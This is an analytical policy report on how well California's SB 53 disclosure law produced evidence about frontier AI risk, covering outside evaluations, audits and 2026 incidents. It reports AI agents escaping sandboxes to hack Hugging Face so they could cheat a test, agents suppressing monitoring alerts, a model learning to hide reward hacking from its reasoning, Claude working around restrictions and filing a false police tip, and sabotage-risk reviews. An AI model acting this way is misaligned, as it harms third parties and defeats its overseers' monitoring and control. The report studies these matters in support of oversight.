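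The Gujarat auditors were qualified outsiders who risked losing their certification, yet under the old arrangement they still produced reports that the regulator considered useless. An AI developer has an even more direct interest in the results of its self-assessment. But the Gujarat auditors compared their readings with a numerical limit, and anyone with the right equipment could repeat those readings. There is no agreed limit or instrument for measuring how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that conflicts of interest distort measurements, but much weaker evidence about how to fix AI assessments. The plants that cleaned up also had reason to fear punishment for high readings, whereas SB 53 has no penalty for an alarming test result.

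### Self-reported emissions and paid-for ratings

Companies' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, like their disclosures under SB 53, reach the public without being audited. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the inventory with chemical concentrations measured by Environmental Protection Agency monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

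This casts some doubt on the 45 percent fall in releases that seemed to show the inventory was working. The mismatch doesn't prove that factories lied, because it could also come from poor estimates or from pollution that monitors pick up from other sources.

De Marchi and Hamilton also used a statistical check based only on the first digits of figures. In many collections of real measurements, about 30 percent of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's Law. If a chemical's monitor readings show this kind of pattern, the factories' reports should too, and a departure from it suggests that some of the reported figures may be inaccurate. The check needs a large number of figures in a common unit, which AI developers don't publish.

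Credit ratings are a better comparison for the judgments that follow a test. A company that sells bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

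A rating is partly a forecast, so an agency can favor its client without writing anything it knows to be untrue. A developer is in much the same position when it decides whether its model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. The second rating study found better judgment among people in the same company who had less of a stake in the sale, which is mildly encouraging. AI developers might also get better judgments from assessors who have no part in the launch.

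### An outside test that agreed with the developer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The other is that, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

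The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published its own test of the model on December 1. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and left no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

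AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is appropriate for checking a rating of what a model can do, but it doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. The test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

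Zero Energy resembles OpenAI's second condition, a complete attack on a well-defended target. A test by the security company Irregular bears more on the first, because it asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
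| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard problems than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a problem is for a model. The agreement between OpenAI and AISI depends partly on OpenAI's definition. If the definition had included only the first condition, a skeptic could have used the zero in the last row to argue for a lower rating.

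The agreement is also about a dangerous ability that the model has. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, so an outsider can confirm a "Critical" rating fairly quickly. A developer's claim that its model *can't* do something is much harder to confirm. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might mean that it lacked the ability, or that nobody had found the right way to draw it out. Ratings that are too low are the most serious error for public safety, and a test that confirms the highest rating can't show how often developers make that error. AISI also published its results nearly three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

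A "Critical" rating describes what a model can do, so it can be accurate and still leave out how often the model does such things without permission. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Outside reviews of reassuring reports

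Anthropic has let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review several risk reports in which the company makes the harder kind of claim, that a risk is very low.

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low" but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Part of the argument was that the models were poor at deception on complex tasks. But Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it might have made an honest mistake. It wrote of the tests behind the claim about deception, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities," and discussed whether deception by the models could have distorted its evidence.

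Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), far more than the summary SB 53 requires. The reviewers still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and they didn't think the process would hold up if a developer tried to game it.

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and a revised version from March 3. In its review of the revision, METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but that the reasoning was weak in multiple places. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is the chance that the tests would detect a dangerous tendency if the model had one.

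How much a clean result lowers the likelihood that a model is dangerous depends largely on the tests' sensitivity. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous tendency, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the tendency 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If they would catch it only 30 percent of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 7 percent. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that it had tested for the tendency and found nothing.

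METR was more critical of a separate argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This updated review already accounted for changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

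METR didn't conclude that the risk was high, and Anthropic's conclusion could be true even if the argument for it was inadequate. But legislators who read only that conclusion would have thought the matter more settled than it was. METR thought the sabotage report presented its evidence clearly, so the criticisms don't suggest deliberate distortion. They concern whether the tests were sensitive enough and whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, and faults of that kind are harder to punish as false statements.

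Developers don't always have their assessments reviewed externally. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR has also made its own assessments, which don't depend on a developer's choice of what to argue. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risk of rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had not made it redact anything important to its conclusions. Readers of a company's own redacted report have to rely on the company for that assurance.

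### Google's accidental experiment

Google has published a clear example of how a developer could misread its own model in good faith. In training, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can often catch it by reading the reasoning the model writes as it works, which may openly describe the shortcut.

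In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the written reasoning;
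- features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common;
- the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

In a comparable run, after the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty caused the change.

An assessor who counted only the mentions would have seen a 61 percent drop and sincerely reported that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. The reasoning transcripts would have supported that report. An outsider with only the finished model would also have struggled to find the mistake, because the best evidence was in Google's training records. A developer can therefore discover some errors much more easily than anyone checking its work can.

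The disclosure is a point in favor of developers' candor, since SB 53 probably didn't require Google to mention a run that wasn't part of a production model. But the admission carried fairly little risk. It concerned an accident in a small run, and Google used it to support its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Admitting that a product already on sale had learned to hide its cheating would be riskier. Google did report that Gemini 4 Argon itself had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, alongside the better news that it hadn't sabotaged safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to.

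### What about the assessments nobody checked?

Duflo and colleagues could estimate how often Gujarat's auditors filed false readings because the researchers, not the plants, chose where to repeat the measurements. Nobody has done this for AI. Anthropic gave METR the material for its reviews, and four companies agreed to take part in METR's pilot. AISI needed versions of OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, which it could hardly have obtained without OpenAI's help.

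Suppose developers write 20 risk assessments, outsiders check four, and one of the four turns out to be poorly supported. If the outsiders chose the four at random, one in four would be a reasonable, though very rough, estimate for the rest. If the developers chose them, the other 16 could all be well supported or all be poorly supported. The checked assessments are more likely to be better than average than worse, because developers won't invite outsiders to review work they expect to be embarrassed by, and they take more care when they expect a review. They could still be worse, since outsiders concentrate on the most capable models, which are probably the hardest to assess.

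The existing cases show that a developer can give its own model the most alarming rating and be right. They also show that a developer that shares its evidence with reviewers can still reach a conclusion the evidence doesn't adequately support, and a developer with no reviewer seems unlikely to make that mistake less often. The cases don't show how often either outcome occurs, so they can't be used to estimate the share of dangers that disclosure misses, and the value of disclosure as an early step depends on that share.

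Tentative evidence from Gujarat also suggests that checks improve auditors' work beyond the readings that are checked. When the colleges began repeating readings at plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated started reporting more accurately at those plants, apparently because they realized it could happen again. A frontier developer has less reason to worry about a surprise check, because no outsider can test its model without an invitation while the model is still in-house.

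## What evidence has SB 53 produced in its first year?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still testing in-house escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack probably did more than anything else that year to change California's plans for regulating AI, but SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report it.

Between January and early December 2026, developers published new documents because of SB 53, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law. But much of what developers published resembled their earlier voluntary disclosures, and the state keeps their other submissions confidential.

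### What developers published

Most leading developers already had public safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The first did so in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The six developers below were all on METR's list, and each issued a new or revised framework shortly before SB 53 took effect or in the months afterward. Some may have issued other versions too.

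| Developer | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a new document | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Revision of its existing framework | February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | April 2026 |
| Meta | Revision of its existing framework | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document | May 2026 |
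| xAI | Revision of its existing framework | June 2026 |

Anthropic announced its compliance framework on December 19 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The company was the first major developer to explain in detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks, so SB 53 probably gave readers information about that risk that they wouldn't otherwise have had.

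SB 53's effect on OpenAI's framework is harder to isolate. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, according to AESOP Academy (2026). It also covers harmful manipulation, which isn't part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so at least some of the framework probably exists because of the European code.

The law changed transparency reports even less. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained, a developer that already put the required information in its system cards could comply by continuing to do so. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its "High" risk level for cybersecurity and that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical." These disclosures were important, but OpenAI had published the same kind of rating in February 2025, when no California law required it.

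CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills on frontier AI, finds that the most ambitious ones failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Legislators thus more or less chose a law that is unlikely to reveal much beyond what companies already disclose. SB 53 may matter most when a developer would rather publish nothing, as when xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report. Nobody can observe how many such omissions the law has prevented.

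### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation of a violation came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released and that did have a report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, meaning it could facilitate significant cyber harm. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

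The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. These safeguards were meant to keep a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

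OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in the company's tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

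The Midas Project found neither answer convincing. OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the group didn't think OpenAI could prove that the new one lacked the ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

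OpenAI's position on autonomy is hard to check because the company, by its own account, had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Its position on the wording has a more basic problem, which is that a promise doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer can explain what it meant in the same document that launches the model. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exemption doesn't cover violations of a framework, so a sincere misreading might not protect OpenAI. The company could, however, have lawfully changed the rule before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

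The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on the complaint appears to have followed.

The episode shows disclosure working to a limited extent. A group with no access to OpenAI's models found a possible violation within days by comparing two public documents. SB 53 made the discrepancy a possible offense rather than just an embarrassment, but it didn't create the evidence, because OpenAI already published both kinds of document before the law.

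A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. The Midas Project based its complaint on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has had a separate framework for legal compliance. If a future model doesn't meet a commitment that appears only in the older, voluntary document, OpenAI can argue that SB 53 doesn't apply. The complaint may not have prompted this change, since Anthropic had already divided its documents the same way.

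### The attack on Hugging Face

The models that attacked Hugging Face were running as agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a testing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the models got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

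California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

In this case the victim knew first, which is awkward for the argument behind SB 53 because it assumes that developers know more about their models than anyone else. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" that its agents were escaping. A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, although a duty to monitor might help it notice.

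OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, but had little chance of keeping it secret once Hugging Face knew. In May, OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a coding platform, to share answers to tests. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers uncovered it, though OpenAI may not have known about them earlier.

One admission seems to have made others easier. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its model Claude had hacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked other companies too.

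### The words that left it out

According to Constantin, Politico reported that the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident," and three of the four kinds of incident that qualify require actual harm.

The most important limit is that a loss of control is reportable only if it causes "death or bodily injury." OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has suggested that the attack on Hugging Face injured or killed anyone.

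Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, is debatable. The agents subverted a control when they left the sandbox, but they did it by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't obviously a deception of OpenAI. The law also excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior, and OpenAI could argue that a test of hacking ability was one. Another condition is that catastrophic risk must have materially increased, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it had.

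A later discovery might fit the fourth kind better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception and OpenAI thought this materially increased catastrophic risk, it had to notify the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days. The public has no way to find out whether OpenAI notified OES.

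Legislators narrowed SB 53's wording late in the process to satisfy its opponents. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now considers its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's other channels didn't fill the gap. OpenAI had not deployed the experimental models, so it owed no transparency report on them. It might have had to mention the attack in its next confidential summary of risks from internal use, but only if it had assessed the attack as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the commitments on internal use in its published framework, so a careless test could be a violation even when its consequences aren't reportable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." If those policies include its published framework, SB 53's penalties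 might still apply.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described less dramatic incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

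In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

SB 53 wouldn't have shortened that delay even if the false tip had counted as a critical safety incident. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. The report would have gone to OES, and the law doesn't require a developer to tell the people or organizations its model has affected, so the Philadelphia police would still have depended on Anthropic to tell them voluntarily.

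Anthropic published these findings although SB 53 apparently did not require it to. The report came after two months of news about escaped agents, when reporters and officials were already looking for more cases, so fear of exposure may have contributed as much as candor. Reputational pressure seems to have done more to get these findings published than the law's reporting duty did.

### What OpenAI asked for

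On August 21, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models couldn't get around a developer's internal controls.

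OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" improves on the current law because it would include near misses. The table applies the current and proposed definitions to incidents from 2026. The answers are inferences from the wording, except for Politico's conclusion about Hugging Face.

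| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Within OpenAI's proposed definition? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to Politico | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health database | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful, because a public wiki may hold little confidential information |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | Possibly, if they deceived OpenAI | No, because OpenAI isn't a third party |
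| Claude sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | Probably not, because it exposed no confidential information |

The proposal would have covered the incident that embarrassed OpenAI most, but not others that might be just as informative. Bonta alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's internal infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. An agent that can do that might be able to turn off the monitoring that would detect its next escape, so officials have good reason to want to know. OpenAI's request for stronger internal cybersecurity addresses the same danger, but stronger security would not by itself ensure that officials learn when it fails.

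Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, also want more reporting. They write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What the confidential channels have yielded

The public has learned nothing from SB 53's confidential channels so far. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that OES will produce anonymized yearly summaries of the incident reports. The first isn't due until January 2027, and there is no public count of the incidents that developers reported to OES in 2026.

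The first OES summary may be hard to interpret. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those events injured anyone, OpenAI could truthfully have reported no loss-of-control incidents, so readers would learn very little from a total of zero about how often models escape. If the total were small, readers might guess which of the few large developers each incident involved, unless OES left out most of the useful detail.

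The internal-use summaries are more relevant to the events of 2026, because they concern models that developers use in-house. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a standard three-month schedule, under which a company would have filed about three summaries by December. But SB 53 doesn't require OES to publish a yearly summary of these documents, so outsiders may never learn whether they contained any warnings.

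*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers could reuse the confidential reports in public disclosures, with the sensitive parts removed. That would take little extra work, since the documents already exist, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

Critics are harsher about the whistleblower channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the channel and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. For example, an engineer who noticed odd traffic leaving a sandbox would not get SB 53's special protection unless handling such risks was part of the job.

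The protection also covers only reports to officials or to certain people inside the company. On July 24, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice the Hugging Face attack. If those sources worked at OpenAI, SB 53 didn't protect them for talking to Reuters. The Attorney General's first anonymized summary of whistleblower reports isn't due until 2027, so nobody outside the government can yet tell whether employees are using the official route.

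### Enforcement through other laws

Bonta had begun investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Some of his leverage came from a binding agreement OpenAI signed with him when it restructured in 2025, rather than from SB 53. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

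The caption of Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law can also cover business practices that violate other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

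OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge every major lab had identified. He told Boone that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

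Bonta describes that engagement very differently, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested his allegations yet. But if the figure of more than 80 losses of control is accurate, it is some of the most valuable evidence of the year. It became public because a state official was investigating a particular company, and SB 53 gives officials no comparable investigative power. According to the MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarizes, governments can't use existing AI laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so they have to borrow investigative powers from other laws or sue.

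Private groups, which can't sue under SB 53, have also used older law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for several of the incidents it describes.

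### Did the evidence reach policy?

Evidence about escaped agents reached California's policymakers quickly. On September 18, CalMatters reported that Newsom had ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans amid alarm over the incidents. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published its recommendations for mandatory standards and independent testing on November 18, less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

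This supports part of the case for evidence-generating policy. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom asked for empirical evidence before imposing stricter rules, and he moved toward such rules when strong evidence appeared. Casper and colleagues had warned that demands for evidence can become an excuse for delay. That didn't happen here, at least in the executive branch, but legislators still have to act.

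But SB 53 doesn't seem to have supplied the evidence that mattered. California's governor cited "dozens of recent incidents" when announcing the recommendations, in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The best-known incidents became public by other means. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the July attack, and OpenAI announced it. Outside researchers found the attacks from May. Anthropic, Meta and Google volunteered or confirmed cases of their own, and reporters added details that companies had left out.

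Officials elsewhere also relied on the press. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from other states sent OpenAI a letter arguing that the company had failed to ensure its testing environment was isolated. The letter cited Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware.

The first yearly summaries that SB 53 requires aren't due until 2027, so they could not have influenced the November recommendations. The Department of Technology's first annual advice on the law's definitions is also not due until January 1, 2027. Confidential filings might have influenced the recommendations, since the state agency that wrote them consulted OES and outside experts. If so, the public can't examine those filings or judge whether they support the recommendations.

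SB 53 is mostly responsible for Anthropic's compliance framework and partly responsible for OpenAI's. It also gave the Midas Project's complaint legal force. The leading developers would probably have published most of their system cards and risk ratings without the law, though perhaps less reliably. The law seems to have had little to do with the reports of escaped agents, which changed policy most.

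California didn't need an incident to discover this gap. Before legislators passed SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned them that the most serious risks might emerge well before a model's release. A defender of the law could still reasonably argue that the gap was useful evidence. SB 53 gave California a specific definition to test against real events, and within weeks of the attack both the law's author and one of the companies it regulates wanted to extend it.

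## What standards and verification would add

By the end of 2026, governments had adopted or proposed several additions to the kind of disclosure SB 53 requires. They address different defects, so a law can fix one without fixing the others. A common reporting format makes results easier to compare, but a company that tested carelessly can still fill it in. An auditor might catch the careless testing, but won't help officials learn about an incident that nobody has to report.

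| Law or proposal | Main addition to disclosure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Detailed rules on assessing and reporting risk; outside evaluators in many cases | In effect; companies choose whether to sign |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office to oversee developers | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
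| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | State standards for assessing AI, and state-designated verifiers | Signed in September 2026; use is voluntary |
| California's AB 1405 | Public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence | Signed in September 2026 |
| California's recommendations of November 18 | Baseline standards, mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown power | Proposed |

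The New York dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

### Rules on what to report

A disclosure standard can make vague reports more specific and different companies' reports comparable. Sometimes it can do this without prescribing a test, by requiring companies to publish enough information for a reader to convert one result into another.

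Suppose developer A reports that its model breached 65 percent of simulated networks, and developer B reports 10 percent. If both must also state how many attempts they allowed, readers might learn that A's model had ten attempts at each network and B's had one. If the attempts were independent, A's model succeeded on about 1 − 0.35^(1/10), or 10 percent, of them. With that one extra number from each developer, readers can tell that the two models are about equally good at this task.

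Among the rules already in effect, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code comes closest to such a standard. Signing the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. But the EU's AI Act binds companies with the most powerful models whether or not they sign, and following the code is one way to show compliance. A company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining how it tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes a random sample of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so the company can't pick only the reassuring ones. The public may get no more than a summary, so the code helps European regulators much more than it helps a Californian comparing two companies.

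Under California's SB 813, a seven-member commission would write two kinds of public standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes the bill as it stood in June. A "minimum compliance standard" would help auditors check whether a system meets state law. An "advanced safety standard" would go further and address, among other things, whether the risk is appropriate given how severe and likely the harm is.

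The minimum standard can add little to SB 53, because it measures compliance with a law that lets companies choose their own tests. The advanced standard could fill that gap, but no company has to meet it. An earlier version of SB 813 offered an incentive by presuming that the developer of a certified model was not liable for harm it caused, unless someone proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which summarizes related bills. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in 2026 listed no such incentive. Companies might still meet the standard voluntarily to impress customers or insurers, though neither group has shown much interest in catastrophic risk.

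The November recommendations would make standards compulsory. According to the Governor of California, the state rather than the companies would set the baseline, and all AI companies would have to follow it. SB 53 covers far fewer developers. The state would also refer to national and international standards, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Referring to those standards would help a developer that already writes detailed reports for the EU.

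Some progress may be possible without new legislation. *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues' guide to implementing SB 53, lists how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be among the choices California has to make early, because early choices will shape how the state manages risk for years. The state could probably publish an example framework showing the detail it hopes to see. A developer could ignore it, but would then have to explain to reporters why its own framework was less detailed.

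### What an auditor would check

Even with better reporting rules, the developer is still in charge of its own assessment. Independent verification addresses that problem, but "audit" can mean either an auditor checking whether a company did what it promised or an evaluator checking whether the company is right about the risk.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor every year and give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described the bill shortly before the governor signed it. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods.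 State officials can see the full report, and the company publishes a summary.

If a company promises "appropriate expert testing" and has one biologist look over a model's answers for an afternoon, an Illinois auditor could truthfully certify that the company kept its promise. The audit requirement dropped from SB 53 had the same weakness.

A compliance audit would still have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards its framework required. An auditor could have examined the evidence on the model's autonomy that the Midas Project couldn't see, and would have had to describe any material deviation it found. But if audits are yearly, the audit could come many months after a release.

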